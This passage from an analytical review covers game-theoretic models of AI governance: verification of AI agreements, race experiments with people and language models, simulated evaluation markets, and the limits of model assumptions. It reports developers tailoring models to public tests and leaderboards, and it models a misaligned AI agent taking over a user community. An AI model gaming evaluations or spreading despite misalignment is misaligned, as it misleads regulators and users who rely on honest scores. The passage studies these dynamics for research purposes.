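States could use the methods that rely on people fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Technical methods could be more precise, but many are not yet built or thoroughly tested, and states could probably evade them for now. States could add some taps and sensors to existing data centres, but security features inside chips might require replacing the chips.

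Monitoring may also get harder during a pause, because as chips improve and algorithms become more efficient, a violation needs fewer chips and is easier to hide. Gan holds the cost of monitoring fixed, so the agreement could fail sooner than month 18.9 unless inspectors' methods improved at least as fast as chips and algorithms. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting chip manufacturing as a costly way to gain time. This would also make the response window shrink more slowly.

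### When inspections are a threat

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider that expense negligible compared with the cost of an arms race and argue that the main obstacle is what inspectors learn. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side would rather use the information against it than keep the agreement. When no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states can't reach an agreement that depends on inspections. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

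Their evidence includes Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the years before the 2003 war. Its government feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow it. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

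The objection is easy to add to Gan's game. At the start of the pause, the agreement is worth 1.64 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, so a country would refuse to join if inspections exposed secrets worth more than 0.64 to it. By month 18, secrets worth 0.05 would be enough.

Agreements on AI look difficult to verify, partly because an inspector who copied a model's parameters would take away what the agreement was meant to control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that inspections of technologies with both civilian and military uses have to be more intrusive when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and that they reveal more when the technology is widespread in a country's economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman draw on this work to conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

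An agreement that covers only superintelligence might be easier to verify, because developing it would require enormous data centres that satellites could see. States could also keep military AI out of the buildings that inspectors visit. However, satellite images don't show what a data centre is doing, and developers can use the same chips to serve customers and to train a more powerful model. Inspectors would still have to find out how the owner divided the chips between these uses.

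Confidential computing might let a state test a rival's AI model without seeing the model itself. A secure chip runs a test that both sides have approved and releases only the result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, and a state would also have to trust that its rival hadn't tampered with the chips.

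A case described by Coe and Vaynman gives some reason to think that the risks of inspection can become less of an obstacle to agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range nuclear missiles in two rounds. In the first, they considered the risks of inspection severe and reached no agreement. By the second, they considered the risks mild and signed a treaty that included inspections.

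## Tests with human players and language models

The models described so far calculate what players would do if they followed certain decision rules. Researchers have also had people and language models play some of the games to see what they actually do.

### A race for two pounds

The main experiment with people is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5.

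Participants played in random pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

In each round, a player earned 1 point if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the 100-point prize, worth £2, for whoever was ahead at the end. Players who tied got 50 points each.

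Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for instance, a winner who had made unsafe moves half the time faced a 30% risk.

### What theory predicts

Suppose that each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Their average earnings would be as follows.

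| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe when the maximum risk is below 51.5%, and for both to be safe when it is above 92.1%. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria, so the 60% and 90% groups faced a trust dilemma. At 60%, a player should be safe only if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will be, while at 90% it needs to be only 3% sure. On this reasoning, the 90% group should have been much safer than the 60% group.

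Players can also react to each other. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can make one unsafe move, stay half a step ahead and win with little risk, so always being safe is not an equilibrium strategy at any of the three risk levels. The researchers added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With these included, the only equilibrium at the 90% risk level is for both players to start safe and copy. A player who does this against an unsafe rival ends half a step behind and misses the prize, but keeps about 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for being unsafe throughout.

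Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) later ran the same race with language models. Their paper, *Humans Are More Diverse*, gives the main prediction of the evolutionary version as 99% unsafe moves in the 10% group, 98% in the 60% group and 2% in the 90% group.

### What people did

After the first round, participants were unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypothesis that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, as those two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The 10% group was unsafe more often than the other two, by 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations.

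Even that modest effect of risk is uncertain. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When they controlled for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. If the rival had just made an unsafe move, the odds that a participant would make one were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. The link was weaker in a second analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their moves.

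The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Position also depends on earlier choices, because unsafe moves put a player ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

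The experiment also does not show how much competition itself contributed, because every participant had a rival. A comparison group without rivals would help to measure its effect.

The researchers could make their evolutionary theory resemble the data by adding a lot of randomness. In the best-fitting version, a player has only a 62% chance of copying someone who earned 50 points more, compared with 50% if the choice were random. The theory can accommodate the results but would have been of little use for predicting them.

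### The same race with language models

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the race, and compared 60 sets of moves from each model with those of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, the people's average share of unsafe moves was 56%. The models' averages ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that average, making unsafe choices 54% of the time. But the rival's last move carried only 7% of the weight in predicting its choices, compared with 48% in a statistical model of people's choices. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to people on this measure, at 51%, but was unsafe only 22% of the time. Choosing a stand-in for human players by its average would therefore give a different model from choosing one by its reactions to a rival.

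People also varied much more than the models. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, Claude Opus 5 used two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. This matters for simulating a race, because one reckless competitor can put pressure on everyone else, and a simulation with copies of a single model may not include one.

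Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Its choices were closer to the equilibrium than people's, so a language model may be a poor substitute for people partly because it plays better.

Other models may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. They did not give this test to the seven models in the main comparison, which may well do better.

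Pham and colleagues told some models, on a six-step scale, how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Going from the lowest step to the highest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured willingness to take risks had almost no correlation with unsafe moves (−0.015).

In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The race models generally predict more risk-taking as competitors are added, but neither language model's rate rose steadily. However, there were only 30 races of each size per language model, and the payoffs in each round changed with the number of players.

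### Language models as users, developers and regulators

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the game of Alalawi and colleagues. Three copies of the same model played the user, the developer and the regulator, without communicating.

In the original theory, users who can't see whether a regulator is strict often end up adopting unsafe AI. When GPT-4o played the users, it mostly refused to adopt, even in some games where adopting would have earned a payoff of at least 0.8 and refusing would have earned nothing, so it was evidently not just maximising its payoff. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the refusals reflect public mistrust of AI in the model's training data.

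Conditional trust, where users adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules, had opposite effects on GPT-4o and Mistral Large in one-round games. It made GPT-4o's players more trusting and more compliant. With Mistral Large, users refused to adopt AI, developers broke the rules and regulators didn't enforce them, even when enforcement reduced the regulators' payoff only slightly and the theory predicts cooperation.

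Buscemi and colleagues also had the players play ten rounds. When GPT-4o played the roles, developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while users' trust stayed low. When Mistral Large played them, the players cooperated less at first and then recovered.

In another test, one player at a time was given a personality, such as a cautious developer or a strict regulator. The test used a one-round game with conditional trust and cheap enforcement, in which GPT-4o had cooperated when no player had a personality. With a personality added, the usual result for both models was that users did not adopt, developers did not comply and regulators did not enforce. Users did adopt in a few combinations, including some with a risk-taking user. It is hard to see why describing one player as strict or cautious should make cooperation less likely, and the result may reflect the models'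 sensitivity to wording more than the effects of regulation.

Balabanova and colleagues had the same two language models play the version of their game that includes commentators. With both models, commentators investigated when being right improved their reputation enough. Developers complied more when commentators investigated them than when commentators investigated regulators. Regulators mostly didn't enforce the rules in either case, although the theory predicts that they often would if commentators investigated them.

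The prompt makes these results less informative than they look. It lists the payoffs for all sixteen combinations of choices and tells the model to maximise its reward. In the published example, the regulator earns less by enforcing the rules in all eight situations it could face, so a model playing the regulator only needs to compare the payoffs to choose not to enforce them. The prompt also labels the choices "Option A" and "Option B" without explaining which is which, and for three of the four players it describes the choices in the opposite order from the payoffs. A model that tried to use the descriptions as well as the payoffs could easily have been misled.

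### A simulated market for evaluations

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market over 40 months, with six developers, an evaluator that publishes test scores, a regulator, four types of funder, a media outlet and 51 groups of customers. In one version, language models make the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules govern the customers and the media. In the other, fixed rules govern everyone.

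The regulator sees only public information, such as scores and reported accidents. It can escalate from voluntary commitments to advice, compulsory disclosure, audits and finally sanctions. In one run, customers reacted to a critical accident well before the regulator did. The leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in the month of the accident, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later. This result comes from a single run, and the simulation uses a formula to determine how customers react.

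Dave and colleagues mainly studied whether the evaluator should keep its tests private. Developers can tailor their models to a public test, raising their scores without benefiting customers. In ten runs with language models, moving from public to private tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of the 13 tests and widened it on the other 3. With rules alone, the gap narrowed on 9.

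One of the tests with a wider gap covered clinical reasoning. The public version mostly rewarded medical knowledge. The private version gave more weight to general reasoning, at which the developers' models were already better, so their scores rose although they were no more useful to doctors. A regulator that relied on such a test would overestimate the models.

The researchers wrote this difference between public and private tests into the simulation, so it can't show that real private tests have the same fault. It does show that the gap depends on which skills developers go on to improve. As a result, applying the same change in weights to the developers' starting abilities gives the wrong direction for three of the tests.

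A smaller experiment let the evaluator sell developers extra attempts at a test and early access to new tests. Extra attempts can raise a developer's score through luck alone. The best of ten equally noisy results is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Meta did something similar when it privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. The sales seemed to make the simulated market more concentrated when rules determined the developers' decisions and less concentrated when language models did. Neither effect is well established, and only two pairs of runs used language models.

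The regulator had the same settings in every reported run, so the simulation hasn't yet compared different kinds of regulation. Dave and colleagues describe it as a way to generate hypotheses, not forecasts.

### From players to companies

A board of directors might take fewer risks than a person on Prolific, because it has lawyers, more time and a reputation to protect. But it might take more, because it is competing for billions of dollars instead of £2 and other people would suffer much of the harm from an accident. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A regulator therefore can't use the percentages to predict how often real developers will cut corners. The pollution audits in Gujarat are better evidence about incentives, because the auditors were doing their normal jobs for real pay.

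Language models may also repeat what they have read. Buscemi and colleagues argue that their game was too unusual to appear in the training data. That was plausible for the models they used, but the game and its predicted outcomes have been online since 2024, and newer models may have been trained on them.

Experiments with people are still useful for finding behaviour that an equilibrium doesn't predict. In theory, the 90% group had a much stronger reason to be safe than the 60% group, but people behaved the same in both. If managers are similar, a penalty calculated to be just large enough may not work. Players' choices were also linked to their rival's last move, so it might help to show developers promptly when their rivals are being safe. Researchers could test this by letting some pairs see each other's moves at once and others only after a delay. They could also add an inspector to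 the game and test whether heavier fines leave the violation rate unchanged, as the simplest inspection game predicts.

Researchers can cheaply test such designs on language models before paying participants, and instructions that confuse a model may confuse people too. The models' choices will also matter in their own right if companies and regulators ask them for advice on strategy. A line about the executive's attitude to risk had a large effect on those choices, so whoever writes the instructions could largely determine the advice.

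## How far the results depend on the assumptions

An experiment can show whether people play a game as the theory predicts, but not whether the game has the right players and payoffs. If those are wrong, a valid deduction from the model may not describe the real industry. Economists have long argued about how useful such deductions are.

### What kind of knowledge a model gives

*Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (Rubinstein, 2006) compares economic models to fables, which leave out most of life so that one theme stands out and are not meant to be tested. On this view, the useful lesson of the inspection game is that a heavier penalty may reduce inspections instead of violations, and the game's 5% violation rate is not an estimate for any industry.

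One of Rubinstein's examples shows how far behaviour can be from an equilibrium. Two players each name an amount between $180 and $300. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named the higher one pays the other $5. If both name $300, either could get $304 by naming $299 instead. The same reasoning applies to each lower amount until both name $180, the only Nash equilibrium. When Rubinstein put this question to people invited to public lectures, about 13% chose $180 and 56% chose $300. No money was at stake, but the majority chose sensibly, because naming $300 would earn more than $290 against most of the other answers, while naming $180 can never earn more than $185.

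*Credible worlds* (Sugden, 2001) argues that a model describes an imaginary world, and that applying its results to the real one is an inductive inference, like expecting one city to resemble another. The inference is stronger if the imaginary world is a believable account of what could have been true. A developer that drops an expensive test because it expects no inspection is more believable than fifty leading developers that copy each other.

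Dani Rodrik, another economist, is more concerned with choosing among models. In the World Economic Forum's *What is dividing economists?* (2015), Rodrik compares models to maps, since a driver and a cyclist need different ones, but adds that choosing a model is considerably harder than choosing a map. Rodrik advises checking a model's critical assumptions, the ones whose failure would overturn the conclusion. A Cato Institute review of Rodrik's work gives the example of a minimum wage, which reduces employment if employers have to take the going wage as given but can increase employment if they influence wages.

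In models of AI governance, a critical assumption can look like a technical detail. For instance, whether a safety rule for deployers backfires may depend on when the firms agree on a price. Rodrik concedes that economists rarely attach enough "model commentary" explaining what a model is for and what it should resemble. Ingrao, in *Models in Economics*, goes further and questions how economists can claim to practise a hard science while treating their models as fictions. That objection has some force here, because a policymaker can easily see an illustrative percentage without being told that it is illustrative.

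### Possibilities, conditions and forecasts

Results in this literature differ in what would prove them wrong. *The Two Genie Game* shows that a whole community can adopt an AI system that passes its own safety audit and still leaves the community worse off. One consistent example is enough to establish this, so only a mathematical mistake could refute it. But the example doesn't show how often this would happen.

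*Both eyes open* finds that good auditing is worthwhile above a certain payment if the government discovers every missed violation and developers can see how good their auditor is. A market where both conditions held and well-paid auditors still did poor work would be evidence against this result.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan compares an 18-month race with a 69-month takeoff under a common rule. The paper states that these numbers describe a scenario, so anyone who quotes the 69 months without the inputs behind it is turning it into a forecast, which events could contradict.

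### More than one equilibrium

The trust dilemma between two developers (the example with H = 5) has two equilibria. Both developers are safe in one and earn 4 each, and both are unsafe in the other and earn 0. Two researchers who agree on every payoff could still make opposite predictions, because predicting which equilibrium will occur requires a further rule for choosing between them. If players settle on the equilibrium that pays everyone more, both will be safe. If players in a large population copy those who are more successful, unsafe behaviour will spread, because against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, unsafe behaviour earns 1.5 on average and safe behaviour earns 0.

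*Both eyes open* uses imitation to choose between equilibria when the risk is moderate. For rare combinations of parameter values, its game also has an equilibrium in which one company is safe and the other isn't, but the imitation method never selects it. With only a few leading developers, that outcome seems worth considering.

The paper acknowledges that large companies may plan ahead more and imitate less than small ones. It argues that a few companies can still compete over many applications of AI. They don't know which applications will be profitable or how much safety work each needs, so they experiment and copy whoever does well. The paper calls its method a useful first approximation.

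This defence is reasonable for decisions that companies make often, such as how thoroughly to test another customer-service product. It is weaker for the largest training runs, which a handful of companies plan months ahead. It doesn't work for a catastrophe, because there may be nobody left to imitate afterwards.

### Payoffs that nobody has measured

Gan set the market's reward for a head start at the level that makes racing firms put half their computing power into capability research. For some plausible inputs, no reward has that effect.

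One such case is a takeoff shorter than about 13 months. With an 18-month takeoff, a month's delay removes 10.8 hundredths of hazard through extra safety knowledge and adds 2.6 through longer exposure to dangerous models. With a 9-month takeoff, it removes 11.0 and adds 6.4. The added hazard is larger because the same total danger falls in fewer months. The net benefit of delay then peaks when firms devote 16% of their computing power to research and shrinks as they devote more. A firm whose rivals choose 50% would do better either by almost stopping or by racing at the maximum of 95%, so 50% can't be an equilibrium. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so the method can't handle part of that range.

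The method also fails, for a different reason, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Even without a prize, a firm refuses a month's delay that removes less than 0.75 hundredths of hazard, because it is impatient and neglects the shared hazard. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, a month's delay removes only 0.63 hundredths. Firms would then exceed 50% without any prize, and the market would have to reward slowness to keep them at 50%.

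Firms race at the maximum when Gan keeps the original reward for a head start and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, so neither failure means that they would slow down.

The calibration also largely determines one of the main results. Gan attributes about 94% of the gap between a racing firm's standard for accepting delay and the industry's standard to the contest for the prize. But at the assumed speed, a month's delay removes 8.3 hundredths of hazard, of which the firms' other motives account for only 0.75 hundredths, and Gan's method assigns the rest to the contest.

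The direction of the results depends less on the assumptions. When Gan doubles the takeoff to 36 months and refits the model, a common rule still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. The dispute over whether rival states face a prisoner's dilemma is harder to settle by varying the assumptions, because a different payoff can change which game the states are playing.

### Players and motives left out

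In most of these models a fine is final, but in practice a developer can appeal. In the European fine example, a 33% chance of detection was enough to deter a developer. If courts overturned half of such fines, the chance of detection would have to be 67%. Legislatures can also change the rules. A developer that expects much stricter laws after an accident has a reason to be careful beyond today's fines, while one that expects its lobbying to succeed has less reason to comply.

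These games model employees mainly as whistleblowers, although employees can do more than report wrongdoing. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A model that treats a company as one player can't represent a conflict in which the staff prevail over the board.

Founders' beliefs may matter as much as profits. Suppose two founders each think the other's AI would cause a catastrophe with probability 30%, and their own with probability 10%. By their own estimates, staying out leaves the risk at 30%, while racing with an even chance of winning lowers it to 20%, so each would race even if the winner's profits were taken away. If the true risk is 30% whoever wins, the race makes nobody safer. Good evidence about each other's precautions might persuade them to stop.

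### Safety as a single number

Many of the models measure safety on one scale. *The Two Genie Game* shows that this can hide differences over how much each kind of harm matters. Its users choose between an AI agent that seeks their approval and one that audits each request for harm before granting, changing or refusing it, and they sometimes switch after hearing about each other's experiences. The audit scores four kinds of harm and combines the scores using fixed weights, which may differ from the community's.

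With only two kinds of harm, deceit and greed, the audit might weight them at 0.9 and 0.1, while the community weights them equally at 0.5. If the audited agent reduces harm from deceit by 2 and increases harm from greed by 6 compared with its rival, the audit records an improvement of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.2, but the community's welfare changes by 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −2.

A misaligned agent can still take over if it is much more useful to each user than its rival. It would not spread if users found it inconvenient. Once everyone uses it, they have no recent experience of the rival to compare it with, and nothing in the model leads them to switch back.

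### What a proof checker can check

The Lean proofs in *The Two Genie Game* cover, for example, how large a community has to be for the audited agent to have the advantage. If the agent spreads by itself once a share X* of users have adopted it, and the paper's other conditions hold, any community with more than

$$\frac{1}{\tfrac12-X^*}$$

independent members is large enough. For X* = 40%, that means more than 10.

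Some mathematical conditions remain assumptions. The most important is that the sum of the agent's advantages when shares X and 1 − X of users have adopted it is never negative. The result depends heavily on this condition, because adding up these pairs comes close to showing that the agent is favoured overall. Lean checked sufficient conditions for the assumption in four families of distributions, but the assumption doesn't hold for every community.

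Lean can't check the assumptions about people. The paper assumes that users eventually notice when an agent hasn't done what they asked, that they tell each other, and that a new convert's testimony counts as much as an experienced user's. In a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*, Sugden says that a model's assumptions must fit both each other and what we know about real causes.

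A proof checker such as Lean also wouldn't detect that a researcher had entered the wrong payoff. The published table in *Both eyes open* omits a speed advantage from one cell, and Lean would have verified any valid deduction from that table. AI is making deductions easier to check. Gan, for instance, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra. This should reduce errors in the reasoning, so a larger share of the remaining errors will be in the assumptions.

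### Inspection models in practice

Two other fields have used similar mathematics to plan real inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 100 canisters with 2 kilograms in each. A state would have to empty four canisters to obtain 8 kilograms, and inspectors who weigh 44 canisters at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four. Because the inspectors work to a target probability of detection, they don't need to know how much the state wants a bomb.

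The method only addresses how to sample at declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons partly at undeclared sites, where nobody had been sampling. This failure was visible enough that in 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a new model agreement giving inspectors wider access.

Police at Los Angeles airport began using a program called ARMOR in 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. It treats the police as a Stackelberg leader whose routine an attacker can study. Suppose one dog team guards two terminals, and an undetected attack is worth 6 to the attacker at terminal A and 3 at terminal B. If the team tosses a coin each day to choose a terminal, an attack on A is worth 3 on average. If it spends two thirds of its days at A, an attack on either terminal is worth 2 on average. But if the police have the two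 values the wrong way round, an attack on B is worth 4 under this schedule, which is worse for the police than the 3 under a coin toss.

Researchers could compare ARMOR's schedules with simpler ones in simulations and ask officers whether the schedules were workable, but they couldn't count the attacks ARMOR prevented. AI oversight meets some of the conditions that made these models useful, depending on the task.

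| | Repeated events | Known payoffs | Measurable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Yes | No, but a detection target replaces them | Yes, for declared material |
| Airport patrols | Patrols, but not attacks | Police estimates | Partly |
| AI developers' reporting duties | Yes | Roughly | Yes, except for hidden incidents |
| Safety tests of new AI models | A few times a year per developer | Poorly | Poorly |
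| A race to very powerful AI | No | No | Perhaps only afterwards |

A regulator could test an inspection model on routine duties fairly soon, by varying how often it checks developers' records and counting the violations, but no one could test a model of a race to very powerful AI this way.

### Do race models encourage racing?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is risky even if no race is under way. It can make rivals feel insecure, discourage them from talking and make caution look like losing. They were concerned more with political rhetoric than with mathematical models, but race models use the same language.

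The trust dilemma shows how the harm could arise. In the example with H = 5, a developer needs 80% confidence in its rival to stay safe. If talk of a race lowered that confidence from 85% to 75%, the developer would no longer stay safe, even though no payoff had changed.

One reply is that most papers on race models warn against racing, and some identify conditions under which rivals would slow down together. Another is that companies and governments would compete even if nobody modelled it, so avoiding the word "race" would mainly make the problem harder to analyse. Both replies are fair, but they depend on readers taking in the warning as well as the payoffs.

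A survey by Rubinstein suggests that a formal model can lead people to focus on the one goal it contains. Students advised a company on how many of its 196 temporary workers to keep during a recession. When a table showed the profit for several options, 16% of mathematics students chose the most profitable one, and many preferred to save more jobs. When a formula gave essentially the same information, about 75% of students in every group that received it, including the mathematicians, maximised profit. The question was hypothetical, but a government official who sees only payoffs for winning and losing may likewise overlook the option of not racing.
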